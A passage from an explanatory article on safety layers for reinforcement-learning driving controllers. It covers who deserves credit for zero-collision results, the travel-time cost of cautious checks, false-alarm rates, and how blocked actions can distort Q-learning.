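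The claim also depends on the simulated conditions. The network received exact speeds and distances. The other drivers followed a built-in model that kept them at least a 1.5-second headway plus 3 metres apart, or 33 metres at 20 m/s. The car held its speed during the lane change and could not abort it. A sensor error, or a driver who accelerated to close the gap, could cause a crash, but the simulation included neither. A separate layer that rechecked the gap during the lane change would add protection that this network lacks.

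### Who deserves the credit?

If a safety layer's assumptions hold, it prevents collisions whatever the network proposes, so a driver choosing actions at random would be just as safe with the layer as a trained one. To separate the network's contribution from the layer's, researchers would need to test both the network and a simple rule-based driver, each with and without the layer.

Mokhtari and Wagner ran three of these four tests. They tested their double DQN with and without the look-ahead check, and a rule-based driver without it. They did not test the rule-based driver with the check. That combination might also have reached zero collisions, in which case the network's only advantage would be a faster or smoother crossing.

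Chen and colleagues tested their barrier-function controller without a learned decision-maker. On a fixed path, it steered around a stationary obstacle and a moving one. It also reached a target point among three obstacles. They later used the double DQN to choose lanes on two longer roads with several obstacles, but didn't compare it with a simple lane-choice rule on the same roads. The tests show that the controller can avoid obstacles by itself, but they don't measure how much the network adds.

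Yan and colleagues' training figures provide indirect evidence. With action checking, 100% of two-lane training drives were collision-free, including the earliest, when the network was untrained and many of its actions were random. The check must have prevented crashes in those early drives with almost no help from the network. The Delft University of Technology thesis *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles* tested two safety layers around a double DQN in CARLA and reports zero collisions both during and after training. It covered only simple tasks, driving straight and avoiding other vehicles on a straight road.

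The network's contribution is easier to see in how often the car completes its task than in how often it avoids collisions. On the exit ramp, the car with action checking alone avoided collisions in 99.7% of tests but took the exit in only 42.3%. With the combined method, it took the exit in 80.2%. With the rule-based takeover, it had few collisions but almost never took the exit.

### The price of caution

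Mokhtari and Wagner's safety check raised the average crossing time from 24.6 to 30.1 seconds, or 22%. At the junction with hidden traffic, the cautious network in *Ensemble Quantile Networks* took 24.0 seconds instead of 15.8. Some of that extra time is reasonable because it avoids risk, but some may be unnecessary.

False alarms are likely to outnumber correct ones when danger is rare. Suppose one decision in 1,000 would lead to a crash and a predictor classifies 95% of both safe and dangerous decisions correctly. It would raise about 53 false alarms for every correct one. A predictor trained on equal numbers of safe and dangerous examples, as in *SARAD*, needs a separate test at realistic frequencies of danger to measure what share of its alarms are false.

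Braking can also cause collisions, so a safety layer that always brakes when in doubt would expose the car to that risk. Under the backup rule in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, the lorry stops only if it can do so before the junction, because stopping in the middle could cause more collisions. Yan and colleagues' layer blocks the "slower" action when a vehicle behind is too close.

A safety layer can also interfere with learning. In the example with the van, it blocks the lane change every time, so the network gets no training data on the result and its estimate of 12 for that action may remain uncorrected. The maximum in the training target then passes the error on to earlier states, and the car may learn to get into situations where the forbidden lane change has a high estimated value. Double learning does not solve this, because both copies of the network lack the same data.

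One remedy is to take the maximum only over actions that the layer would allow, so that the previous state's target uses 10 instead of 12. Yan and colleagues cite earlier work on constrained Q-learning that builds such limits into the update. In that work's own tests, the method outperformed both reward penalties and a Lagrangian method.

That remedy keeps the false value out of the targets, but the network may still propose the lane change and rely on the layer to block it. If a sensor then misses the faster car, the layer allows the lane change. The Delft thesis tested two ways to prevent this dependence. One adds invented experiences of the blocked actions to the training data, and the other changes the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. With both, the network learned not to propose unsafe actions.

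Other researchers could check for the same dependence by counting how often the layer intervenes late in training, then counting crashes in simulation with the layer switched off. If the car crashes as soon as the layer is off, it has no other protection when the layer's assumptions fail.
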